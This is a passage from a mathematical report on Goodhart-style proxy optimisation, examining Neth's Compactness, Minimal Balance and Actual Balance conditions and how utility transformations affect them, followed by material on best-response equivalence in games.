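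To show that this has little to do with proxy failure, Neth applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to the sum in the example. True utility becomes σ(x + y), which lies between 0 and 1. The best state is still near (3.32, 3.32), with utility 0.9987, and maximising x still leads to (4.25, 0), with utility 0.9859. Maximising the proxy misses the best state just as before, but Compactness no longer holds.

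Neth adds that unbounded utilities cause problems under uncertainty, citing *Infinite Prospects* by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Isaacs (2020). In their example, Lin values money in proportion to its amount and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble, which pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The ticket is worth more to Lin than any finite sum, even though its payout is certain to be finite.

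Someone offers Lin $100 to swap a ticket on one coin for a ticket on a different coin. Lin spends $50 on the trip, learns on arrival that the other ticket pays $16, and keeps the original. Lin would have made the same choice whatever the result, so the trip was bound to leave Lin $50 worse off than staying at home.

This supports the objection less than it may seem to. Russell and Isaacs blame the preferences behind the gamble, say explicitly that nothing is wrong with infinite utilities, and distinguish their arguments from the familiar ones for bounded utility. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) goes further and defends unbounded utility in ethics as compatible with a desirable decision theory. Within the model, compactness also requires utility to be unbounded below, so the troublesome gamble would need unlimited losses. But a continuous utility function is bounded on a closed and bounded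 feasible set, so no such gamble over feasible states exists. The sigmoid case supports the objection better because it requires no view about gambles.

### How cardinal is Compactness?

Neth proves that Compactness survives every positive affine transformation. Let v = au + b, with a > 0. Then v(s) ≥ r exactly when u(s) ≥ (r − b)/a. Every set of the form {s : v(s) ≥ r} is therefore also a set of the form {s : u(s) ≥ t}, with t = (r − b)/a, so if all the sets for u are compact, all the sets for v are too.

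Compactness survives affine transformations, but the sigmoid destroys it while preserving order, so an order alone is not enough. Neth concludes from these two facts that Compactness demands more realism about utility than its rivals, since Minimal Balance needs only the best states and Actual Balance needs only an order. But transformations that are not affine may also preserve Compactness. The rest of this section shows, with an argument developed for this report, that Compactness requires much less than an interval scale.

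Cubing u preserves Compactness. Since u³ ≥ r exactly when u ≥ ∛r, the upper level sets stay the same and only their thresholds change. By Stevens's test, Compactness therefore does not need an interval scale.

More generally, let v = f(u), where f is continuous, strictly increasing and unbounded below. For any r, there is a number m with f(m) < r. Every state with v(s) ≥ r then has u(s) > m, so by Compactness for u, the set of affordable states with v(s) ≥ r is bounded. It is also closed, because v is continuous, so v satisfies Compactness. If f is bounded below instead, v has a floor and Compactness fails. The transformation f(u) = −e⁻ᵘ is unbounded below, so it preserves Compactness even though it puts a ceiling on utility and shrinks differences near the top.

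The only thing Compactness takes from the numbers, beyond their order, is that they go down without limit. That can be removed by replacing the level r with a state:

*For every state t, the affordable states that are at least as good as t form a compact set.*

This ordinal version does not involve utility levels, so it is invariant under every order-preserving transformation. Strict monotonic transformations can break ties, but a continuous one cannot in this model. If x and y tie under u, then y with slightly more of any feature is better than x under u and hence under v. As the extra amount shrinks to zero, continuity gives v(y) ≥ v(x). The same argument with x and y exchanged gives v(x) ≥ v(y), so v(x) = v(y).

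The original condition implies the ordinal version, since we can set r = u(t). Conversely, a utility function that satisfies the ordinal version and has no floor also satisfies the original, because for every r some state t has utility below r. Compactness is therefore the ordinal version plus the absence of a floor, and Neth's second objection was entirely about the floor. The sigmoid utility satisfies the ordinal version because it ranks states exactly as x + y does, and x + y satisfies Compactness.

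The forward half of the theorem still holds after the change. Its proof uses compactness only for the set given by the chosen r and doesn't depend on the sizes of utility differences, so each step remains valid when "utility at least r" is replaced throughout by "at least as good as t". The conclusion becomes that, for any proxy, any state t and any unmentioned feature k, if k's lower bound is low enough, maximising the proxy eventually produces only states worse than t.

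For a utility function with no lower bound, this is the original guarantee. For a utility function with one, it means that true utility can fall arbitrarily close to its lowest possible values. If beauty can fall to −10 in the sigmoid example, maximising happiness takes true utility from at most 0.9987 to about 0.003. The ordinal version cannot measure the size of that loss, but "worse than any state you care to name" captures most of what made the original theorem alarming. Neth's first objection still stands, because the result still depends on how low the bounds are.

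The result for each t requires only that t's own set meet the condition, so it can hold for some states and fail for others. Suppose true utility is σ(x) + σ(y), with the same costs as before, so neither feature alone can lower utility without limit. For a state with utility 0.9, the set is unbounded. It contains (4, y) for every y up to 2, because σ(4) alone is above 0.98. However low the lower bound on beauty, maximising happiness never leads to a state worse than this one.

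For the state (2, 2), worth about 1.76, the set is bounded, because each term is below 1 and so both must be above 0.76. Any lower bound on beauty below about 1.25 is then low enough, including the bound of 0 in the example. Maximising happiness leads to (4.25, 0), worth about 1.49, whereas the same move from (2, 2) was a small improvement when true utility was x + y. Only the set for the present state has to be compact to find out whether a proxy can leave us worse off than we are now.

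## Conditions on the best state and on the present state

Maximising a proxy drives every unmentioned feature to its lower bound, and Compactness does not reliably show whether this is harmful. Neth proposes replacing Compactness with two conditions. Minimal Balance is about the best feasible state, while Actual Balance compares the present state with others.

### Minimal Balance

*In every feasible state that maximises true utility, some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.*

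Every state that maximises the proxy has all its unmentioned features at their lower bounds, and Minimal Balance rules this out for any state that maximises true utility. So anyone who maximises the proxy misses the true optimum.

Let F be the set of feasible states with all unmentioned features at their lower bounds. In the happiness and beauty example, where the proxy is happiness, F is the bottom edge of the feasible set, from (0, 0) to (4.25, 0). The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), which is not in F, so Minimal Balance holds.

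Neth also gives a case where Minimal Balance fails. The budget is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The unmentioned feature x now uses eight times as much of the budget as an equal amount of y and counts for only half as much in true utility, so the best state is about (0, 3.58). Maximising y leads to the same state. Compactness holds here but fails for the sigmoid utility, which satisfies Minimal Balance, so neither condition implies the other.

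A proxy can miss the optimum even if Minimal Balance fails, because it may give the features it mentions the wrong relative weights. Suppose x + y + z can be at most 5, no feature can be negative, true utility is 2x + 3y + z and the proxy is 3x + 2y. The best state is (0, 5, 0), where the unmentioned z is at its lower bound, but maximizing the proxy gives (5, 0, 0). This cannot happen if the proxy mentions only one feature, because the states in F then differ only in that feature, and true utility and the proxy are both highest where it is largest.

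### What Minimal Balance takes from utility

Neth proves that Minimal Balance survives every max-preserving transformation. Let v be such a transformation of u, and let s be any feasible state that maximises v. Then s also maximises u, so by Minimal Balance for u, some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound in s. This does not depend on which utility function we use, so Minimal Balance holds for v too.

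The proof uses only half of the definition of a max-preserving transformation, namely that every maximiser of v is a maximiser of u. It still holds if some maximisers of u are not maximisers of v. Strict monotonic transformations therefore preserve Minimal Balance as well. Minimal Balance can fail if v has maximisers that u lacks. If v is constant, for example, every feasible state is a maximiser, including those in F. If v has no maximiser, the condition holds trivially, so Minimal Balance does not imply that a best state exists.

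The condition is also weaker than fixing the location of the optimum, since it holds for any function whose best states all lie outside F. Suppose true utility in the happiness and beauty example is x + wy, where w is the value of a unit of beauty relative to a unit of happiness. If both features are above zero in the best state, then 2ʸ = w2ˣ there, because the ratio of marginal costs must equal the ratio of values. When the whole budget is spent, y is therefore above zero exactly when w is greater than 1/19.

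Someone who thinks w is 1/2 places the best state near (3.74, 2.74), and someone who thinks it is 2 places it near (2.74, 3.74). They disagree about the optimum but can both accept Minimal Balance. Neth writes that all that matters is that some utopian state is best, but by this report's own calculation, the condition requires slightly less than that.

### The argument from bargaining

To explain why we would expect the best state to lie outside F, Neth compares the features to people bargaining over fixed resources. True utility represents the best settlement among all of them, and the proxy represents the best settlement among only some. Minimal Balance then means that the best overall settlement gives something to at least one party the proxy leaves out.

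The comparison draws on John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that each bargainer gets some payoff from every possible agreement and some payoff if the talks fail. Nash's rule picks the agreement that maximises the product of the bargainers' gains over failure. The product is zero if any bargainer gains nothing, so whenever some agreement would benefit everyone, the rule chooses one that does.

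Nash derived the rule from four axioms. One of them, Pareto optimality, excludes any agreement that could be improved for one bargainer without hurting another. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, replaced this axiom with the requirement that every bargainer gain something, and obtained the same rule for any number of bargainers. Mutual gain is therefore central to Nash's solution. Minimal Balance requires less, because it protects only one unmentioned feature.

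Nash's theory requires a scale for each bargainer's payoffs, but the comparison with Minimal Balance uses only the fact that both sides gain from the settlement. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1. If both payoffs are linear in the tariff, Nash's rule sets it at 1/2. If the candidate's payoff is the square root of the tariff instead, the rule sets it at 1/3. This change preserves the order of the candidate's payoffs but moves the settlement, and both sides still gain.

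A more serious problem is that true utility need not behave like a product. In the earlier case, x + y can be at most 5 and true utility is x + 2y. If failure leaves both features at zero, Nash's rule gives (2.5, 2.5), but the best state is (0, 5). When utility is a sum, a large amount of one feature can make up for having none of another. Bargainers can insist on a gain because each can walk away, as Kıbrıs notes, but that reason does not apply to features.

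The bargaining argument therefore supports Minimal Balance mainly for values that already combine like a product. In the happiness and beauty example, true utility is a sum, but the best state is still balanced, because each further unit of a feature is harder to produce than the one before. Neth's research example seems more persuasive than the bargaining analogy. If a department's papers have the lowest possible significance, publishing more of them can hardly make up for it.

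### Actual Balance

Neth concedes that a global optimum is "a lot to ask". A proxy that misses the best state may still improve on the present one. For example, maximising happiness improves on (2, 2) even though Minimal Balance holds.

Actual Balance therefore refers to the present state, s₀:

*Some unmentioned feature k is above its lower bound in s₀, and every feasible state where k is at its lower bound is worse than s₀.*

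For the department, this means that its papers now have more than minimal significance, and that minimal significance would be worse than the present no matter how many papers it published. Less extreme trade-offs may still be improvements. Neth connects the condition with Chesterton's Fence, the advice not to remove something before learning why it is there.

Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. If Actual Balance holds, every feasible state with k at its lower bound is worse than s₀. Since s₀ is also feasible, none of those states can be best, so k is above its lower bound in every best state.

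Actual Balance also guarantees harm in the long run. If the optimisation converges, it converges to a state where every unmentioned feature, including k, is at its bound. That state is worse than s₀, and because true utility is continuous, every state from some point on is also worse than s₀. True utility may rise first, as it does from (3, 3), or fall immediately, as it does from the true optimum.

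In the happiness and beauty example, no state without beauty has a utility above log₂ 19, or about 4.25, and Actual Balance holds exactly when the present utility is above that value. Both Minimal Balance and Actual Balance hold from (3, 3), where utility is 6, but only Minimal Balance holds from (2, 2).

The condition is stronger than necessary when a proxy leaves out several features. For example, suppose that in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content platform each feature has a lower bound of zero, and revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being now stand at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a true utility of 16. Maximising revenue plus engagement quality gives about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), which lowers true utility to 14.14.

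Yet Actual Balance fails. If only diversity falls to zero, the other three features can each reach 5.77, for a total of 17.32. The same total is possible if only well-being falls to zero. The harm depends only on every state in F, where *all* the unmentioned features are at their bounds, being worse than the present. This weaker condition, worked out here, still implies Minimal Balance, and Neth's derivation of Minimal Balance from Actual Balance uses nothing stronger.

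The essay *Constructing Goodhart* gives one reason to think the present state is likely to be good enough for Actual Balance. People tend to make the improvements that involve no trade-offs, so we should often expect to start on the Pareto frontier, where pursuing one objective must harm another. In the happiness and beauty example, every state on the frontier except the two corners has a true utility above 4.25 and so satisfies Actual Balance.

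But this depends on how much the unmentioned feature matters. If a unit of beauty is worth only a tenth of a unit of happiness, the frontier state (1, 4.17) has a utility of about 1.42, and maximising happiness raises it to 4.25 even though beauty falls. So if we start on the frontier, maximising happiness is certain to harm something else we value, but it doesn't necessarily reduce true utility.

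### Which comparisons Actual Balance needs

Neth proves that every strict monotonic transformation preserves Actual Balance. Whether k is above its bound in s₀ does not depend on utility. If u satisfies Actual Balance, then u(s₀) > u(s) for every feasible state s with k at its bound, so v(s₀) > v(s) for any strict monotonic transformation v of u.

A max-preserving transformation can make the condition fail. Let v = u + c, where c is the cost function, equal to 2ˣ + 2ʸ − 20 in the example. For feasible states c is at most zero, so v is never higher than u and equals u only where the whole budget is spent. Every best state under u spends the whole budget, because any remainder could buy more of some feature. So v has the same highest value as u and reaches it at the same states. It is also continuous and strictly increasing, as the model requires.

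The table compares u with this v and with another function, which swaps the utilities of the two best states listed and leaves the other utilities unchanged.

| State | u | u + c | u with two values exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.32, 3.32), the best state | 6.64 | 6.64 | 6.58 |
| (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | 6.58 | 6.64 |
| (3, 3), the present state | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| (4.25, 0), where the proxy leads | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

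Under u + c, the present state is worse than the state the proxy leads to, because (3, 3) leaves a fifth of the budget unspent. Actual Balance fails even though the optimum has not moved. In the last column, the optimum has moved, so the change is not max-preserving, but Actual Balance still holds because the same states are worse than the present state.

The exact scope of the condition is again worked out here. Actual Balance depends on utility only through the set of feasible states that are worse than s₀. Any transformation that keeps or enlarges this set preserves the condition, however it changes the order of states within the set or outside it. The table shows that some of these transformations are not max-preserving, and that some max-preserving transformations don't preserve Actual Balance.

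According to Neth, Actual Balance requires more realism about utility than Minimal Balance, since it needs "some order of states", possibly an incomplete one. That is right if we compare only the two invariance theorems, because every order-preserving transformation is max-preserving. But the conditions themselves require much less than an order. Minimal Balance only separates the best feasible states from the rest, and Actual Balance only separates the feasible states that are worse than the present one from the rest.

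A sceptic about value may find the comparison with the present easier to accept. Even if the members of a department have no view of what the ideal department would be like, they can agree that they would be worse off publishing only worthless papers. Actual Balance is still the stronger claim, since it implies Minimal Balance, but it relies on judgments that people are in a better position to make.

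### Proxies that mention everything

Neth posted the paper in June 2026, and few responses have been published so far. Cross and colleagues responded in August with results on tradeoff proxies. They do not dispute either balance condition, but their results show a limit to both. A tradeoff proxy mentions every feature, so no unmentioned feature can be above its bound. Actual Balance therefore fails, as does Minimal Balance whenever a best state exists, yet the proxy can still do harm.

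Their theorem about the Pareto frontier can fill part of this gap if we set its utility level to that of the present state. Some tradeoff proxy then leaves us no better off than now if and only if some state on the frontier is no better than now. If the present state is (3, 3), which has a utility of 6, such proxies exist, because (4, 2) has the same utility and the frontier states with more happiness than (4, 2) are worse. If the present state is (2, 2), no such proxy exists, because every frontier state has a utility of at least 4.25. Like Actual Balance, this test requires only comparisons with the present.

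### The size of the loss

Neth defines two measures of how much true utility we lose by optimising a proxy, which the balance conditions don't measure. Both measures assume that one state s* maximises the proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus u(s*). Actual proxy loss is u(s₀) − u(s*).

In the example, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40 using unrounded values. The actual loss is about 1.75 if the present state is (3, 3) and about −0.25 if it is (2, 2). A negative loss means that the proxy improves on the present state. The ideal loss is never smaller than the actual loss, because the best state is at least as good as the present one.

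Minimal Balance guarantees that the ideal loss is positive, and Actual Balance guarantees that the actual loss is positive. So every max-preserving transformation preserves the sign of the ideal loss, and every order-preserving transformation preserves the sign of the actual loss. Under u + c, the actual loss from (3, 3) changes from 1.75 to −2.25.

The sizes of the losses depend on the scale used to measure utility. Doubling u doubles both losses but keeps their ratio, which is about 0.73 from (3, 3). Applying the sigmoid keeps the order of all states but changes the losses to about 0.0128 and 0.0116, which raises the ratio to 0.91. Almost everything we could lose relative to the ideal then seems to be a loss relative to today as well.

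Neth uses the ideal loss to decide whether to avoid the proxy. If finding and maximising true utility requires giving up m units of utility, it is worth doing when m is less than the ideal loss. That comparison makes sense only if m and the ideal loss are on the same scale.

We don't need the scale, however, if we describe the cost as part of the state. Suppose measuring beauty uses up some of the budget and leaves an amount B for the two features. Dividing B equally gives a true utility of 2 log₂(B/2), which is above log₂ 19 when B is above 2√19, or about 8.72. Measurement can use up to 11.28 of the original 20 units before the proxy becomes the better choice. Our calculation compares one state with another, so the answer is the same under every order-preserving transformation.

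Under uncertainty, the scale of the utility function matters again, even for a comparison with the present. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) judge an AI system against "contemporary value", roughly the value of the designer's starting point before deploying any AI. For a system that manages an energy grid, this is the value of running the grid as people run it now. Formally, contemporary value is the highest expected reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences.

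A system with uncertain results is a gamble. As with the earlier gambles, an order-preserving change to the utility function can reverse the system's ranking against the present state, which is certain.

Neth proposes including uncertainty without changing the theorems by letting each feature in a state be an expected value, such as expected happiness. Actual Balance then still requires only comparisons between such states. But true utility cannot depend on how features vary together, so the model cannot represent, for example, a preference for happiness and beauty to occur in the same places.

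### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a designer who can try to avoid the harm from a fixed proxy by giving the robot a new one at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this does not help, because the robot might destroy a large amount of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, and the only safe policy is then to switch the robot off at once.

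They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, so that it lowers unmentioned features only to pay for gains in the proxy. The designer chooses the proxy's features by their sensitivity, which for feature i is

(∂u/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ),

or the true utility gained per unit of budget spent on a small increase in i. At (4, 2), the sensitivity of happiness is about 0.09 and that of beauty about 0.36, so moving some of the budget from happiness to beauty raises true utility.

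If the proxy includes the most sensitive features and assigns them the same value as true utility does with the other features at their current levels, any efficient gain in the proxy near the current state also raises true utility. The designer can keep updating the proxy this way as long as the robot moves slowly enough between updates. From (4, 2), the designer would use beauty as the proxy until the two sensitivities were equal, at about (3.32, 3.32).

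With more features, this guarantee may end before the state reaches the optimum. If the proxy can hold J features, the guarantee ends once the J + 1 most sensitive features are equally sensitive. To reach the optimum, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell pair the most sensitive feature with the least sensitive one and require the robot to keep all the others constant. They show that this process converges to the best states if Compactness holds, u is concave, c is convex, and both functions are twice continuously differentiable.

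Sensitivities describe local trade-offs, which many changes of scale preserve. If v = f(u) and f has a positive derivative everywhere, then by the chain rule, replacing u with v multiplies all the sensitivities at a state by the same positive number, f′(u), so the designer picks the same features. The positive derivative matters because cubing u, which preserves the order of states, makes every sensitivity zero where u is zero.

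A max-preserving transformation can change which features the designer picks. With only two features, it cannot change the choice on the frontier if v is also concave and differentiable, because every trade-off there leads either towards the optimum or away from it. Three features are enough for a counterexample, worked out here. The budget is x + y + z ≤ 9, and no feature can be below zero. Under u, a feature at level t adds utility at the rate e^(0.1(3 − t)). The function v is the same except that the rate for x is e^(0.04(3 − x)). All the rates equal 1 when the feature is at level 3, so both functions have their only maximum at (3, 3, 3).

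Each unit of a feature costs 1, so these rates are also the sensitivities. At (1, 2, 6), they are 1.22, 1.11 and 0.74 under u, and 1.08, 1.11 and 0.74 under v. If the proxy can contain only one feature, a designer who relies on v chooses y. An efficient robot may then increase y by reducing x. A small shift of this kind raises v by 0.02 per unit but lowers u by 0.12 per unit, so knowing the optimum does not guarantee that each step is an improvement.

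The final state depends less on which function the designer uses. Both functions in this example satisfy the assumptions of the convergence result, so pairing the most and least sensitive features leads to (3, 3, 3) with either one.

Neth doubts that this method is practical. The designer would have to measure every feature at some point, and measuring a feature's sensitivity requires measuring true utility, which we use proxies to avoid because it is difficult. Keeping unmentioned features constant is also hard if we cannot observe them.

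Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means maximising a proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, which every order-preserving transformation preserves. On the route from (3, 3) that first spends the unused budget on happiness, we would stop at (3.58, 3), with a true utility of 6.58, instead of continuing until it fell to 4.25. In practice, it can be hard to know when to stop, because the harm may appear only after a delay, or true utility may fall for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster.

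## Best responses and equilibria in games

In a game, a player's best choice may depend on what the other players do. A transformation of the player's payoffs therefore leaves their behaviour unchanged only if it preserves their best choices for everything the others might do.

A game consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff, or utility, for each player from every combination of strategies. The players choose at the same time. A player who picks one strategy for certain plays a pure strategy, and a player who picks at random with fixed probabilities plays a mixed strategy. A belief gives a probability to each combination of strategies the other players might choose. A best response to a belief is a strategy with the highest expected payoff under it. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. John Nash proved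 in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, although it may involve mixed strategies.

As with lotteries over feasible states, a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy in the mix is one. So we only need to check pure strategies to see whether a transformation preserves best responses, but the check must cover every belief, including those that leave the player unsure what the others will do.

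### A stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting stag gives a payoff of 4 if the other hunter does the same and 0 otherwise. Hunting hare always gives a payoff of 3.

Hunting hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, while hunting stag is worth 4 if the other also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. A hunter who is certain of the other's choice should therefore match it, so the game has two pure equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. If the other hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag has an expected value of 4q, so a hunter is indifferent when q = 3/4. This gives a third equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and neither can gain by changing the mix.

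Squaring the payoffs turns 4, 3 and 0 into 16, 9 and 0. This preserves their order, so the best responses to pure strategies and the pure equilibria stay the same. But if the other hunter hunts stag with probability q, the expected payoff from hunting stag is now 16q, so a hunter is indifferent at q = 9/16, and the mixed equilibrium moves to that probability. A hunter who gives the other a 65% chance of hunting stag would choose hare under the original payoffs (3 against 2.6) but stag under the squared ones (10.4 against 9).

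| Payoffs | Both hunt stag | Stag alone | Hare alone | Both hunt hare | Indifferent at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3/4 |
| squared | 16 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9/16 |
| doubled, plus 5 if the other hunts hare | 8 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 3/4 |

The change in the last row preserves the best response to every belief. Doubling the payoffs doesn't affect which strategy is better, and neither does adding 5 when the partner hunts hare, because the hunter gets the extra 5 with either strategy. But the change moves the best outcome for both hunters from hunting stag together to hunting hare together, so it isn't max-preserving as a transformation of utility over the four outcomes.

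In a stag hunt, neither hunter can choose what the other does, so neither ever chooses between "both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare", as a single person who could pick any outcome would. Best responses therefore contain no information about which equilibrium is better for the players.

### Three kinds of equivalence

Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, define three ways in which two games with the same players and strategies can be equivalent. In the weakest, best-response equivalence, every player has the same best responses to every belief in both games. In better-response equivalence, the two games also agree, for every belief, on which of any two strategies is better. The strongest is VNM-equivalence, named after von Neumann and Morgenstern. It requires that each player's payoffs in the two games satisfy

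v(a, o) = wu(a, o) + Q(o),

where a is the player's own strategy, o is what the others choose, w is a positive constant and Q(o) is a term that the player cannot affect. The first and last rows of the table are VNM-equivalent, with w = 2 and Q equal to 0 or 5.

The two weaker kinds depend on payoff differences. In the original stag hunt, choosing stag over hare gains 1 if the other player hunts stag and loses 3 if the other hunts hare. If the other hunts stag with probability q, the expected gain is q − 3(1 − q). Multiplying both differences by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of the expected gain, so the same strategy remains better. Squaring the payoffs gives differences of 7 and −9, which are not in the same proportion, so the expected gain changes sign at a different value of q.

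Morris and Ui prove that, apart from special cases, two games are better-response equivalent exactly when they have the same strict dominance relations and the payoff differences for every other pair of strategies are proportional between the games. Proportionality is not needed under strict dominance because the dominant strategy pays more whatever the other players do, so it is better under every belief regardless of the sizes of the differences.

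Best-response equivalence only requires payoff differences to be proportional for pairs of strategies that are both best responses to some common belief, and the two games must have the same such pairs. The beliefs at which two strategies tie form a boundary, and a player who always chooses a best response reveals only the parts of that boundary where no other strategy is better.

The payoff difference between strategies a and c is the sum of the difference between a and b and the difference between b and c. If all three differences must keep their proportions, they must share one scale factor, except in special cases. So in a game without strictly dominated strategies, better-response equivalence is normally the same as VNM-equivalence. Best-response equivalence can still be weaker, because some pairs of strategies may never be tied as best responses.

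The special cases are coincidences in the payoffs, and Morris and Ui exclude them with three assumptions:

- A strategy that is at least as good as another against everything is strictly better against everything.
- For any three strategies, the differences between the first and the second are not a multiple of the differences between the first and the third.
- If two strategies are both best responses to some belief, there is also a belief at which the first is strictly best and the second comes next, and another at which they change places.

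The first assumption is used for the result on better responses, the second makes the scale factors equal, and the third is used for the result on best responses. Almost every table of payoffs satisfies all three, meaning that the set of exceptions has measure zero.

### Same best responses, different rankings

One of Morris and Ui's examples shows how the weakest kind differs from the other two. We can think of it as a choice between two bets and staying out, where x and y are positive stakes. The columns are the other player's strategies.

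| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | x | −x | −2x |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second bet | −2y | −y | y |

If the other player's strategies have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the first bet has an expected payoff of x(p₁ − p₂ − 2p₃) and the second of y(p₃ − p₂ − 2p₁). The stakes x and y do not affect the sign of either payoff. The brackets sum to −(p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃), which is always negative, so at most one bet has a positive expected payoff at any belief. Whatever the stakes, the best response is to take that bet if it exists and to stay out otherwise.

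The stakes affect which bet is worse. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, each bet loses 0.6 times its stake on average, so the one with the higher stake is worse. The game with stakes x and y is therefore equivalent to the game with stakes of 1 in the two stronger senses only if x = y. A player who always chooses a best response never has to compare the two losing bets.

Diminishing returns give the same freedom to change payoffs without changing best responses in a large class of games. Suppose a player's strategies have a natural order, such as hours of work, and none is dominated. We can multiply the payoff difference between each strategy and the next by its own positive factor. Morris and Ui prove that all such changes preserve best responses if and only if, for every belief about what the other players will do, the expected payoff rises to a single peak and then falls, which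 diminishing returns guarantee.

They extend the "if" part to continuous choices, where the factors multiply the marginal payoff. For example, suppose two people each work between 0 and 4 hours on a joint project. Someone who works a hours while the other works b receives

a + ab/2 − a²/2.

If a player works a hours and expects the other to work b hours, the marginal payoff of working longer is 1 + b/2 − a, so the best response is to work 1 + b/2 hours. In the only equilibrium, both work 2 hours.

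Multiplying the marginal payoff by 1 + a leaves it zero at the same point, positive below it and negative above it, so every best response stays the same, but the ranking of other choices changes. If the other player works 2 hours, working 1 hour and working 3 hours were equally good before, since both miss the best response by an hour. After the change, working 3 hours is worse than working 1 hour by 2/3, because the factor 1 + a gives more weight to the marginal payoff at longer hours.

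### Transformations that work in every game

A transformation that has to work in every game has much less of this freedom than one chosen with both games known. In later work, Tewolde and Vincent Conitzer consider transformations that have a separate function for each player and each combination of strategies. Each function turns that player's payoff into a new one without using any other payoff. The functions can be arbitrary, so one could take the fifth power of a payoff and another could keep only its sign.

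Such a transformation preserves best responses in every game if and only if it is positive affine, meaning here that it has the form wu(a, o) + Q(o) for each player. The same condition is necessary and sufficient for preserving the set of Nash equilibria in every game.

Tewolde proves this in steps, which are easiest to follow when the player chooses a row and a single opponent chooses a column. First, each column can have only one function, by the earlier argument about a constant utility function.

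Next, take two columns with functions f and h, and suppose the opponent plays each with probability 1/2. Let the first row pay r in one column and k in the other, and let every other row pay s and t. The first row is a best response exactly when r + k ≥ s + t, or

r − s ≥ t − k.

After the transformation, it is a best response exactly when

f(r) − f(s) ≥ h(t) − h(k).

Best responses must not change, so one of these two inequalities holds exactly when the other does. So f and h preserve every comparison between a gain in one column and a gain in the other.

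If t = k, the inequalities show that f is increasing. If the two gains are equal, applying the comparison in both directions shows that they stay equal after the transformation. So a gain of a given size turns into the same new gain in both columns, wherever it starts. An increasing function that turns equal steps into equal steps is a straight line, because equal steps fix its values at all rational multiples of a step, and the fact that it is increasing fixes the values in between. The lines for the two columns have the same slope but may have different intercepts, which gives the form wu(a, o) + Q(o). With several opponents, the proof changes one opponent's strategy at a time.

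Squaring the payoffs can change a player's best responses to a mixed strategy. Suppose the row player has two rows, one with payoffs of 4 and 0 in the two columns and the other with payoffs of 3 and 1. When both columns are equally likely, each row has an expected payoff of 2, so both are best responses. After squaring, the expected payoffs are 8 and 5, so only the first row is a best response.

If all players but one get a payoff of 0 whatever happens, any strategy is a best response for them. A combination of strategies is then an equilibrium exactly when the remaining player's strategy is a best response. A transformation that preserves equilibria in every game must therefore also preserve best responses.

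### One game or all of them

The theorem does not contradict the examples with bets and hours of work, for the same reason that a function chosen before utility is known must preserve order. Tewolde and Conitzer discuss an example by Luchuan Liu in which the player chooses among three rows that pay (6, 0), (0, 6) and (4, 4). If the first column has probability p, the first row is a best response when p is at least 2/3, the second when p is at most 1/3, and the third in between.

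Changing the second row to (2, 5) preserves all of this, because 5 − 3p is at least 4 exactly when p is at most 1/3. The change is not positive affine, because it halves the differences between the second and third rows but leaves those between the first and third unchanged. It doesn't affect best responses in this game because the first two rows are never both best at the same belief. But a rule that always turns a 0 in the second row and first column into a 2 would change best responses in some other games. In a game where every payoff is 0, it would make the second row the only best response to the first column.

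A transformation can also fall outside the theorem by using information about the whole game. Tewolde and Conitzer describe a procedure that repeatedly finds strictly dominated strategies and gives them very low payoffs. This preserves the equilibria of every game, but not all the best responses.

Having the same equilibria is an even weaker relation between games than having the same best responses. For example, in one Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If we lower the second player's payoff from defecting alone to 1, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, because the first player always does better by defecting. But the second player's best response to cooperation changes from defecting to cooperating.

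### How hard it is to compare two games

VNM-equivalence is the strongest equivalence and the easiest to test, since we only have to solve linear equations for w and Q. Liu also found a polynomial-time test for whether a pair of two-player games has the same best responses. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game.

Tewolde and Conitzer prove that the problem is co-NP-hard with three or more players, so no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the simpler question of whether a given strategy is ever a best response to some mixed strategies of the opponents. They show that a method for answering this question could also solve a hard network problem, which is to find K nodes in each of two groups such that every chosen node in one group is linked to every chosen node in the other. In their construction, two opponents each pick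 a node from a different group, and the payoffs make the given strategy a best response only if the opponents spread their probabilities over such a set of nodes.

Deciding whether two games have the same best responses is then also hard. For any game, we can make a copy in which the given strategy has a lower payoff than every other strategy. The game and its copy have the same best responses exactly when that strategy is never a best response in the original game.

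This result depends on opponents randomising independently. Morris and Ui allow beliefs under which the opponents' choices are correlated. We can then treat the opponents as one player who chooses a combination of strategies, so a test for two players is enough. Ye Du proved in 2008 that deciding whether two games have the same set of Nash equilibria is co-NP-hard, even when each game has only two players.

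### Potential games

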